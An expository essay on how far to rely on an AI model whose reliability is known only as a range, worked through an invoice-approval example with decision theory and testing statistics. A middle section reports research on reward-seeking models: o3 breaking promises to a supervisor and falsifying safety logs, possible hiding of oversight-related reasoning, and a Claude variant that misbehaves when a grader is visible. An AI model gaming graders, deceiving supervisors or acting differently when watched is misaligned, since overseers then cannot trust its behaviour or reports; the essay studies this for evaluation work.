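# How far to rely on an AI model whose reliability cannot be estimated precisely

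## The choice to rely on a model, and what it means to lack a probability

Relying on an AI model means acting on its output without checking it first. Such a model learns its behaviour from data, not from rules that someone wrote out, so nobody can work out from written rules how often it will be right. Anyone deciding whether to rely on it would like to know its reliability, the probability that its output is right on a task drawn from its actual use. Often nobody can give a single trustworthy number for that probability. A careful tester may be able to defend a range, say 90 to 99 per cent, but not a narrower one.

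Whether a range is good enough depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a company receives several thousand supplier invoices a month and can either keep having its staff check every one or let a model approve them unchecked. Each correct approval by the model saves $10 of staff time, and each wrong one, such as a second payment on the same bill, costs $190. Both figures are relative to the full staff check, which counts as zero.

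### The reliance threshold

Write r for the model's reliability on these invoices. An unchecked approval gains $10 with probability r and loses $190 with probability 1 − r, so its expected value (the average over a long run of invoices) is

10r − 190(1 − r) = 200r − 190 dollars.

This is zero when r = 190/200 = 0.95. That figure is the reliance threshold, the reliability at which acting on the output unchecked is worth as much as the alternative. For any gain and loss measured against the alternative, the threshold is loss / (gain + loss), so it depends only on the payoffs, not on the model's reliability. If a wrong approval cost $90, the threshold would be 0.90, and if it cost $990, it would be 0.99. The formula treats every dollar as worth the same, which is reasonable for sums this small but would not be for an error that could bankrupt the company.

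Now suppose the company has only an interval estimate, which gives a lowest and a highest value for r but no indication of which value in between is likelier. Three things can happen.

| Interval estimate of r | Expected value per invoice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 to 0.99 | gain of $2 to $8 | rely on the model |
| 0.80 to 0.93 | loss of $4 to $30 | keep the staff check |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | anything from a $10 loss to an $8 gain | undecided |

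The width of the interval matters less than where it falls. An estimate of 0.60 to 0.90 is very wide but settles the choice against the model, because all of it lies below the threshold of 0.95. A much narrower estimate of 0.949 to 0.951 leaves the choice open, but at most 20 cents an invoice is at stake. The choice is hard when the interval extends well past the threshold on both sides, as 0.90 to 0.99 does. Over 10,000 invoices, the company could then lose as much as $100,000 or gain as much as $80,000 by relying on the model. The midpoint, 0.945, would tip the choice against the model by a dollar an invoice, but an interval estimate gives no reason to treat its midpoint as the best guess. Decision theorists have proposed several conflicting rules for this case.

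### Risk and ambiguity

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure. With risk, they know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with fire insurance. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot form such a group, usually because the situation is close to unique. The more common word now is "ambiguity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) defines a prospect as ambiguous when people know the probabilities of its outcomes only partly or not at all.

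Knight soon qualified his distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty. He wrote that the distinction does not affect how a person acts in a single isolated case, because the person estimates the odds and acts on that estimate either way. He then partly retracted this claim, because people make many decisions and their errors partly cancel out.

The difference is easy to see in an invoice department, where the choice is not isolated but repeated thousands of times. Suppose the company knew that r was 0.96 and that errors were independent of one another. Over 10,000 invoices it would gain about $20,000, give or take roughly $4,000, so repetition would have removed most of the risk. But repetition does not remove the uncertainty about r itself. If r could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.99, the average result over 10,000 invoices will still settle close to some figure, but the company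 cannot tell beforehand whether that figure is a large loss or a large gain.

Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) tre ​ats a probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. Keynes denied that every such relation has a numerical value, and he thought that for some pairs of probabilities nobody could even say which was greater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* adds a later point from the philosopher Isaac Levi, that people can decline to name a probability because they judge that any particular number would be arbitrary on the available evidence, and not because they are unclear about their own opinion. A manager who has never thought about the model's reliability might come up with a figure if pressed, but one who has studied every test result and finds that they fit 0.90 about as well as 0.99 will not find a number by examining their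 own opinion further.

### Ellsberg's urns

An old reply to all this is that a person who has to bet will bet somehow, and the bets reveal a probability even if the person claims not to have one. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the reply its best-known form in the 1950s with a set of axioms for rational choice. Anyone whose choices satisfy the axioms acts as though they had assigned one definite probability to each event and picked the option with the highest expected value (strictly, expected utility, which allows for a dollar mattering more to some people than to others).

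In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) used two problems about urns to find choices that reasonable people make, and stand by on reflection, even though the choices violate Savage's axioms.

In one of Ellsberg's problems, Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds 50 of each. A correct bet on the colour of a ball wins $100. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they preferred to draw from Urn II whichever colour they bet on. Preferring Urn II for a bet on red implies that the probability of red in Urn I is below 0.5, and preferring it for a bet on black implies the same for black. The two probabilities then add up to less than 1, although every ball in Urn I is red or black. The pattern hardly changed when people first saw a small sample from Urn I, one red ball and one black.

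The other problem uses a single urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportion. One ball comes out at random, and people compare these bets, each with a $100 prize:

| Bet | Wins on | Winning balls |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 30 |
| II | black | 0 to 60 |
| III | red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| IV | black or yellow | 60 |

People very often prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. The first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r. No probabilities satisfy both conditions, whatever the size of the prize. A smaller group has the opposite preferences, favouring the bet with the unknown proportion each time, which leads to the same contradiction.

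Ellsberg had put these questions to some of the leading decision theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms, and Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully. Others broke them with regret, including Savage himself, who, when Ellsberg last asked, chose against his own axioms and stood by the choice. Knight had imagined much the same comparison between a known and an unknown urn. He had concluded that a person who did not know the mix would in practice have to treat the two colours as equally likely, but the respondents who broke the axioms did not feel they had to.

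Ellsberg's paper is better evidence that thoughtful people can hold these preferences than that most people do, because its questions were hypothetical and the people who answered them were not a representative sample of the public. Later experiments found the preferences in many subjects, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites some that found them less common than textbooks suggest. It also describes a rival explanation from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in which people suspect that whoever offers them a bet has an edge, and this suspicion can produce the same choices even in someone who holds a single probability. The suspicion is reasonable for an invoice department, because people who send false invoices choose the ones they expect to get through.

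Ellsberg's explanation was that a choice depends not only on the payoffs and their likelihoods but also on the quality of the information behind those likelihoods, including how much there is, how trustworthy it is, and whether it is consistent. A manager who would rely on a model known to be right 95.5 per cent of the time, but hesitates to rely on one known only to be right between 92 and 99 per cent of the time, is responding to the quality of the information, since the midpoint of that range is also 95.5. Philosophers still dispute whether a rational person may do this or must settle on a single probability.

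### Sets of probabilities

A person can keep every probability that the evidence leaves open instead of choosing one. This set of probabilities is called a credal set. The lower probability of an event is the lowest value that any member of the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the highest. (For infinite sets, these are the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound.) In the 90-ball urn, the set contains every assignment that gives red 1/3, black some value λ between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − λ. Red's lower and upper probabilities are therefore both 1/3, while black's are 0 and 2/3.

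The upper probability of an event always equals 1 minus the lower probability that it does not happen. So a reliability between 0.90 and 0.99 is equivalent to an error rate between 0.01 and 0.10.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests picturing the set as a committee whose members each hold one definite opinion. For the invoices, each member calculates 200r − 190 using its own value of r. Every member favours relying on the model if their values range from 0.96 to 0.99, but they disagree if the range is 0.90 to 0.99. When new evidence arrives, each member updates by the ordinary rule of conditional probability, and the updated opinions form the new set.

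The set of probability distributions contains more information than the intervals for each colour. The probabilities of black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but they sum to 2/3 in every distribution in the set. Someone who knew only the two intervals could not work out that "black or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3.

Ambiguity can arise even when the probability of success at each part of a task is known precisely. Suppose the model must read the amount on an invoice and match the invoice to a purchase order, and the company knows that the model reads the amount correctly with probability 0.97 and finds the right order with probability 0.96. The probability that it does both is 0.97 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.93 if the two kinds of mistake never fall on the same invoice, and 0.96 if every misreading comes with a wrong match. If the company does not know how often the mistakes occur together,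 it can only place the probability between 0.93 and 0.96, an interval that contains the threshold.

### Balance and weight of evidence

Five heads in ten tosses of a coin and 500 heads in 1,000 tosses both suggest a probability of about one half, but the longer run provides a hundred times as much evidence. Keynes called this amount the weight of the evidence. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but it always adds weight. Keynes illustrated the idea with one urn of known proportions and one of unknown proportions, forty years before Ellsberg's paper.

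People who use a single probability can represent some of this by how far it moves when they see new evidence. For someone who starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, one more head raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to about 0.54 after the ten tosses, but only to about 0.5005 after the thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this captures a real difference, but points out that it gives no reason to prefer a bet on the better-known coin, because both probabilities are still one half for that one bet.

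Keynes was not sure that weight had much practical significance. He mentions its plainest use, deciding whether to find out more before acting, but could see no clear principle for when to stop. If the company's estimate rests on ten test invoices, another hundred could easily move it across 0.95, but they could hardly do so if it rests on ten thousand.

Conflicting evidence is a problem for measuring the weight of evidence by the width of the interval. Peden (2018) defends a measure of this kind in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*. If one large, careful test of the invoice model found it right 99 per cent of the time and another found 90 per cent, the company would have plenty of evidence but still have a wide interval. More testing of the same sort would not narrow it, and the company would need to find out why the two tests disagree.

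Two cases can also share an interval but differ in which values within it are plausible. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, in an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compare a tennis match between two unknown players with a match in which one player is far better but nobody can say which. One half may seem a fair estimate of a player's chance of winning either match, but in the second match the true chance is almost certainly far from one half. Similarly, a model might handle foreign-currency invoices correctly and be right 99 per cent of the time overall, or it might get nearly all of them wrong and be right 90 per cent of the time, with no figure in between plausible. The interval is still 0.90 to 0.99, but checking a handful of foreign-currency invoices would probably show which figure is correct.

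### The system and the single answer

Reliability is measured across all of a model's outputs, but a person looking at one invoice may want to know how accurate the model is on invoices of that kind. Suppose nine invoices in ten are printed and the model gets 99 per cent of those right, while one in ten is handwritten and it gets 69 per cent of those right. Its overall reliability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.96. Approving every invoice unchecked gains the company an average of $2 an invoice, but it gains $8 on each printed invoice and loses $52 on each handwritten one. The company could therefore know the overall reliability exactly and still lose money by trusting the model on handwritten invoices.

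Many models also attach a confidence to each answer, such as "98 per cent sure". This figure applies to the single invoice, but it is also an output of the model, so the company still has to find out how often approvals marked 98 per cent are right.

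## Why a training score does not settle what a model learned

A high training score does not show that a model will be reliable on other tasks. Training raises a model's score on the training tasks by making a great many small adjustments to the numbers inside it. A high final score means most of the model's outputs on those tasks were right. But two models can produce the same outputs on every training task by different methods, and then produce different outputs on other tasks.

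Suppose the false bills among the training invoices were exactly those from suppliers the company had never paid before. One model might learn to compare each bill with the purchase orders, while another learns to reject any bill from a new supplier. Both would get a perfect score in training. In use, the second model would approve a false bill sent in the name of an existing supplier. A model's training outcome is the set of dispositions it acquired, and here two different outcomes produce the same score.

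*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions two well-known real cases. In one, a game-playing program earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. In the other, a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray.

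### Training the same model many times

If training does not fully determine what a model learns, repeating it should sometimes give a different result. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested this by further training 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on the same dataset. In that dataset, MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and in how the training examples were randomly grouped into batches.

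All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on MNLI questions held back from training. A second dataset, HANS, tests whether a model has understood the grammar of a sentence. One simple kind of question swaps subject and object. If the doctor visited the lawyer, for example, it does not follow that the lawyer visited the doctor. The copies' accuracy on these questions ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent.

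According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that failed had done something close to comparing the words in the two sentences while ignoring their order. The paper also describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two groups of copies sit in separate basins, which are regions of low training error with higher error between them. McCoy and colleagues suggested that a model with few built-in biases can reach many such solutions equally easily, so chance determines which one a given copy reaches.

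This is usually called underspecification, the subject of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-back data of the same kind as the training data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring underspecification by counting how many different models fit the data under certain constraints, and using the result to help decide how far to trust a model. This measure would show how many outcomes are possible, but the company also needs to know how often training leads to each one.

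Some of the differences in score between training runs are only noise from the test's limited set of questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes training each of two sizes of BERT 1,000 times on another language task. The error rate on the test questions had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. With the noise removed, the estimates fell to 0.21 and 2.08 points, so copies of the larger model differed in more than their test scores, while copies of the smaller one were nearly interchangeable. Copies of the smaller model that scored in the top 15 per cent on one set of questions beat the average by only 0.09 points on another, so choosing the best scorers helped little. Noise of this size cannot explain the 66-point range that McCoy and colleagues saw, but they saw it only on questions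 unlike the training data.

Much of the training of current models is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Researchers often repeat these runs, but *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) points out that they typically reduce the results to a best or average performance, which hides how much the runs differ. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies how traits pass from a judge to the model it scores, gives one indication of how large the differences can be. In one experiment with 16 pairs of runs, the measured effect was 0.089 in one half of the pairs and 0.031 in the other, although the two halves differed only in their random seeds.

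Models with similar scores at an early stage of training can also differ later. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave an example in December 2026, reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), at about 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. The three models went through different reinforcement learning after pretraining, so the gaps in capability are not evidence of chance variation between repeated runs.

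### Models that pursue the grader's approval

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied reward-seeking, an outcome that training scores are especially bad at revealing. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model produces the same outputs as one that does what the developer intends, so both get the same score.

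To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader by training two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users or company leaders who prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model is siding with the grader. The researchers used training documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

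They applied this to several stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose from the early stages to the late ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and company leaders, the differences changed comparatively little.

A longer paper on the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives figures for a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the task without it.

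| Stage of the o3 run | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and each figure is based on about 300 samples. At the early stage, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its level without them. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general, whichever side they said the grader was on.

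This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but weak evidence about how often that happens, because the stages all come from a single run and are not independent trials. The researchers also limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and OpenAI trained o3 further before releasing it.

It can be hard to tell what further training changed in a model. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports how o3 behaved at different stages of training on a test that pushes the model to falsify safety logs. Between the end of capabilities training and release, the rate of misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and the share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned outside oversight or grading fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The researchers could not yet tell whether the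 model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned to leave thoughts about oversight or grading out of its written reasoning.

### Which traits spread during training

A trait can become more common during reinforcement learning even if the grader never rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, and let ω be how many times as likely the answer is after a training step as before it. For a trait that anyone can read off the answer itself, the change in its average level T is

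ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user. If a training step makes each of those answers 1.2 times as likely and each of the others 0.8 times as likely, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1. The share of answers that agree with the hint rises from 50 to 60 per cent, whether the grader was rewarding agreement or something that happened to go along with it. (For traits inside the model, such as a pattern of activity, the full equation has a second term, because the same answer may show more or less of the trait after the step.)

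Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They trained versions of the model with suggestions that were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, then tested them on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. The models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one, and the equation closely tracked the change. With four options to choose from, copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, so copying was correlated with correct answers in training.

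The reward rule was the same in every version, so to predict the outcome, someone would also have had to know how often the suggestions were right. But the experiment had only three runs of each version and was not designed to show how much the outcome varies by chance. If a training process went wrong 30 per cent of the time, three runs would still all go well about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

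Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a similar approach, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can prevail even if it is very unlikely at the start, provided the training is varied enough.

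The starting point matters in these accounts because if two ways of thinking earn the same reward, training favours neither, and whichever was more likely beforehand remains more likely. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, compares this to updating a prior probability, since the pattern of thought a model ends up with depends on both how likely each pattern was before training and how well it does in training.

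None of this work gives the company a probability that its own model turned out badly. The equations of Soubki and colleagues describe the share of one model's outputs that show a trait. The company wants the share of training runs that would produce a bad model, which can be very different. If every model got 30 per cent of its outputs wrong, the company would know what to expect, but if 30 per cent of training runs produced an unreliable model, it would not know whether its own model was one of them.

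### From training outcomes to a reliability

Suppose the invoice model has one of two training outcomes. If training went well, it is right on 99.5 per cent of the company's invoices. If training went badly, it is right on 60 per cent. Let q be the probability of the bad outcome. Then the model's reliability is

r = 0.995(1 − q) + 0.60q = 0.995 − 0.395q.

With the same payoffs as before, an unchecked approval is worth $9 on average under the good outcome and −$70 under the bad one, or 9 − 79q dollars overall. Suppose also that the company can only narrow q down to between 1 and 30 per cent, perhaps because the experts it asked disagree, as experts on AI risk often do.

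| Probability q of the bad outcome | Reliability | Expected value per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.991 | gain of $8.21 |
| 11.4% | 0.950 | zero |
| 30% | 0.877 | loss of $14.70 |

Relying on the model is worthwhile only if q is below about 11 per cent. The company's range for q extends well above that figure, so the company still can't tell whether to rely on the model.

The range comes almost entirely from not knowing which outcome occurred. Each outcome has an exact reliability, and neither possible model is right 87.7 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 invoices, the company would gain about $90,000 with the good model and lose about $700,000 with the bad one. Real outcomes are less tidy, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the kind of task. With more than two outcomes, the formula for r becomes a longer weighted average, but the problem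 of finding the weights is the same.

### What a passed test adds

Now suppose the model passes a test. Good models always pass it, and bad models pass with probability b. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the bad outcome after a pass is

q′ = qb / (qb + 1 − q).

If b is 20 per cent, an initial q of 30 per cent falls to 0.06/0.76, or about 8 per cent, and an initial q of 1 per cent falls to about 0.2 per cent. This puts the reliability between 0.964 and 0.994. The whole range is above the threshold, so the company can rely on the model and expect to gain at least $2.76 an invoice.

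But the company may not know b. The next table starts from the worst case, a q of 30 per cent before the test.

| Share of bad models that pass | Highest q after a pass | Expected value per invoice at that q |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | gain of $7.34 |
| 20% | 7.9% | gain of $2.76 |
| 30% | 11.4% | zero |
| 50% | 17.6% | loss of $4.94 |
| 100% | 30% | loss of $14.70 |

If the company knows only that b is between 20 and 100 per cent, the pass leaves the upper bound on q at 30 per cent and lowers the lower bound from 1 to 0.2 per cent, so the interval becomes slightly wider. But the company does not need an exact value for b. Good evidence that fewer than 30 per cent of bad models pass would be enough to settle the choice.

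More generally, passing a test multiplies the odds that a model is bad by the pass rate of bad models divided by the pass rate of good ones. If both kinds pass equally often, the odds don't change, however difficult the test is. The training score has this weakness whenever good and bad models would both have achieved it. If good models always pass, a single failure shows that the model is bad, even when bad models pass so often that a pass is barely informative.

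A model that gets 40 per cent of invoices wrong would have about one chance in 27,000 of getting 20 in a row right if they were a random sample of the company's own invoices and the model processed them as it would in normal use. So b can be high only if the test invoices are unlike the real ones or the model behaves differently during a test. Such differences between tests and normal use do occur.

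An experiment at Anthropic shows how much b can depend on the test. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes how Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. On safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading, such as a request for help with a terrorist plot, which it refused, this model did no worse than the normal one. But it could be made to misbehave on the same kinds of request when the prompt said that its answers would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Only the tests with a visible grader could distinguish the two models. No one could have assumed that the damage would stay within graded tasks, because in earlier experiments by Owain Evans and colleagues, training a model to write insecure code had made it behave badly on many kinds of unrelated questions.

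One way to estimate b is to build bad models on purpose and see how many the test catches. Højmark and colleagues checked their method this way, using two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tasks. For the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the measured tendency to side with the grader was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the unmodified model. For the one based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the tendency changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that this model had taken up cheating less thoroughly. A test can catch one kind of bad model much more easily than another, and a model that went wrong by accident may not resemble either of these two.

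The same question applies to the good results that developers now get on tests for cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports that the security company Gray Swan found a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, and 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The more often a model that cheats in other settings would score as low as 0.8 per cent on this test, the less that score should lower anyone's estimate of the chance that Astra cheats elsewhere.

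A second test helps only if it can catch bad models that passed the first. If bad models pass each test 20 per cent of the time and the results are independent, only 4 per cent pass both, and the company's upper bound on q falls to 1.7 per cent. If the same bad models pass both tests, because both leave out the false bills from old suppliers, the bound stays at 7.9 per cent.

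## How test results become an interval, and how much testing it takes

The most direct way to learn a model's reliability is to run it on tasks with known answers and count the mistakes. In an ideal test, the company would draw a random sample of its recent invoices, staff would work out the right decision on each, and the model would process them exactly as it would in normal use. Real tests seldom meet these conditions, and even one that did would leave a range of possible reliabilities. Narrowing that range can take a great many invoices.

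### Tests without a failure

Let f be the model's failure rate, which is 1 − r. If mistakes are independent, the model gets all n test invoices right with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 per cent and 300 invoices, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A model that bad or worse would therefore get all 300 right less than 5 per cent of the time, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 invoices can put the failure rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For other test sizes, the bound is the value of f that solves (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n.

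The 95 per cent means that testers who always set their bounds this way will set them too low in at most 5 per cent of tests. It does not mean that this particular model has a 95 per cent chance of a failure rate below 1 per cent. To calculate that chance, the tester would also need an estimate, made before the test, of how likely each possible failure rate was.

A 1 per cent failure rate also matters more over a batch than on a single invoice. At that rate, the probability that the next 100 invoices are all correct is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

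| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

The company's reliance threshold of 0.95 allows a failure rate of 5 per cent, so 59 invoices without a mistake would be enough. But a model worth using can still fail this test. A model with a true reliability of 0.96 would process 59 invoices without a mistake only 9 per cent of the time, and one with a true reliability of 0.99 only 55 per cent of the time. A mistake in the 59 is therefore weak evidence against the model, and the company would do better to keep testing than to reject it.

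### Error bars on a score

Most tests turn up some failures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard way to handle them, which treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. If the model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95 per cent interval is s ± 1.96 standard errors. For 96 right out of 100, the standard error is about 0.02 and the interval is 0.922 to 0.998.

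The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The formula works badly for small tests and for scores near 100 per cent. If the model gets all 300 test invoices right, s = 1, the standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point, although a failure rate of nearly 1 per cent would still fit the result. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such intervals are usually much too narrow on small, specialised tests, and advise against using them for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

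An exact calculation from the binomial distribution avoids the problem. For 96 right out of 100, it gives an interval of 0.901 to 0.989. This is almost the same as the 0.90 to 0.99 that left the company undecided, so a properly run test of 100 invoices with four mistakes would also leave it undecided.

The number of invoices the company needs to test depends on how far the model's score is from the threshold. If the score stayed at 96 per cent, the lower end of the interval would reach 95 per cent after about 1,500 invoices. If the score were 95.5 per cent, it would take about 6,600, because halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of tests. A model that made only one mistake would need about 110. This company could manage 1,500 because its staff check every invoice anyway. It could run the model alongside them and have the results within a month. An organisation that had to pay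 experts to mark each answer would find the same test expensive.

Many evaluators don't report an interval. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed studies of the fairness of hiring tools and found that 75 per cent of the results had no estimate of variability. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes this as usual in AI evaluation, along with having another AI model mark the answers and treating its raw marks as correct. Error bars on such marks don't account for the marking model's own mistakes.

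### Test items that share a source

The calculations so far assume that each test result is independent of the others. But ten invoices from one supplier usually have the same layout, so a model that misreads one will probably misread the rest. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, this raised the standard error of one Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

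Survey statisticians estimate the loss of information with a quantity called the design effect,

1 + (V − 1)ρ,

where V is the number of items from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same source. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives a rough number of independent items. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well this works on maths problems built from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to the next. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it had one of 9.2 points. Ordinary 95 per cent intervals were equally wide in both cases, about 13.5 points, but the share of them that contained the right value fell from 99 to 51 per cent.

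Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for these problems. If the company's 300 test invoices came from 30 suppliers, ten from each, and results for the same supplier were that strongly correlated, the invoices would count as only about 39 independent ones. Even if the model failed on none of them, the bound on its failure rate would be nearly 8 per cent, too high for the company. But Qiu's estimate of ρ was only 0.037 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories. With that value, the 300 invoices would count as about 225, and the bound would be 1.3 per cent.

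A test with no failures gives no estimate of ρ, because results that are all the same can't show whether they vary together. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores of ten other systems were enough to predict the typical spread of a new system's score to within 3 per cent, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. The company could likewise estimate ρ from how an older model's mistakes were distributed among suppliers, though the new model's might be distributed differently.

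### Combining a test with earlier opinion

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of r before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution. It can be described by a mean m, which is the reliability someone expects, and a weight w, which is the number of test results that this expectation counts for. After s successes in n tests, the new mean is

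(wm + s) / (w + n),

and the new weight is w + n. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model. With a weight of 2 and a mean of 0.5, every reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After 95 successes in 100 tests, the mean is then 96/102, or 0.941.

The new mean is also the probability that the model gets the next invoice right. The company's gain, 200r − 190 dollars, is linear in r, so the company can calculate the expected value of an unchecked approval from the mean alone.

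The result depends on the prior, and a company with little experience of AI models may have no good reason to prefer one prior to another. It can use a set of priors instead. Suppose it fixes the prior's weight but allows any prior mean between 0 and 1, and sees 95 successes in 100 tests.

| Prior weight | Mean reliability after the test | Expected value per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.931 to 0.951 | from a loss of $3.73 to a gain of $0.20 |
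| 20 | 0.792 to 0.958 | from a loss of $31.67 to a gain of $1.67 |

The weight sets how many test results it takes to outweigh an earlier opinion. With a weight of 2, the most pessimistic prior counts as two invoices that the model got wrong before the test began, and with a weight of 20, it counts as 20. A large weight widens the range here, although it normally expresses confidence. It gives more influence to every prior mean, and the company has not ruled any of them out.

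The range has a width of w/(w + n), where w is the weight and n is the number of tests, so ten times the weight requires ten times as many tests to reach the same width. A company that chose a weight of 20 would need 1,000 tests to get a range as narrow as a weight of 2 gives after 100. If the company put no limit on the weight, no amount of testing would narrow the range.

The test results can't determine the weight, so the company has to justify its choice some other way. If it had good evidence from similar models that r was likely to be between 0.90 and 0.98, it could restrict the prior mean to those values. A weight of 20 would then give a range of 0.942 to 0.955 after the test.

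These ranges show how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior, unlike Miller's error bars. Under each prior, r is still uncertain. For 95 right out of 100, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.887 to 0.984, much wider than the 0.931 to 0.951 in the table.

The same approach works for more than two possible results. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to several categories. An invoice department could use it to count harmless mistakes, such as a wrong cost code, separately from double payments. The paper also recommends that testers keep sampling until the interval narrows to a width they chose in advance. The company would find it more useful to stop once the interval no longer contains 0.95.

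### Estimates for several kinds of task

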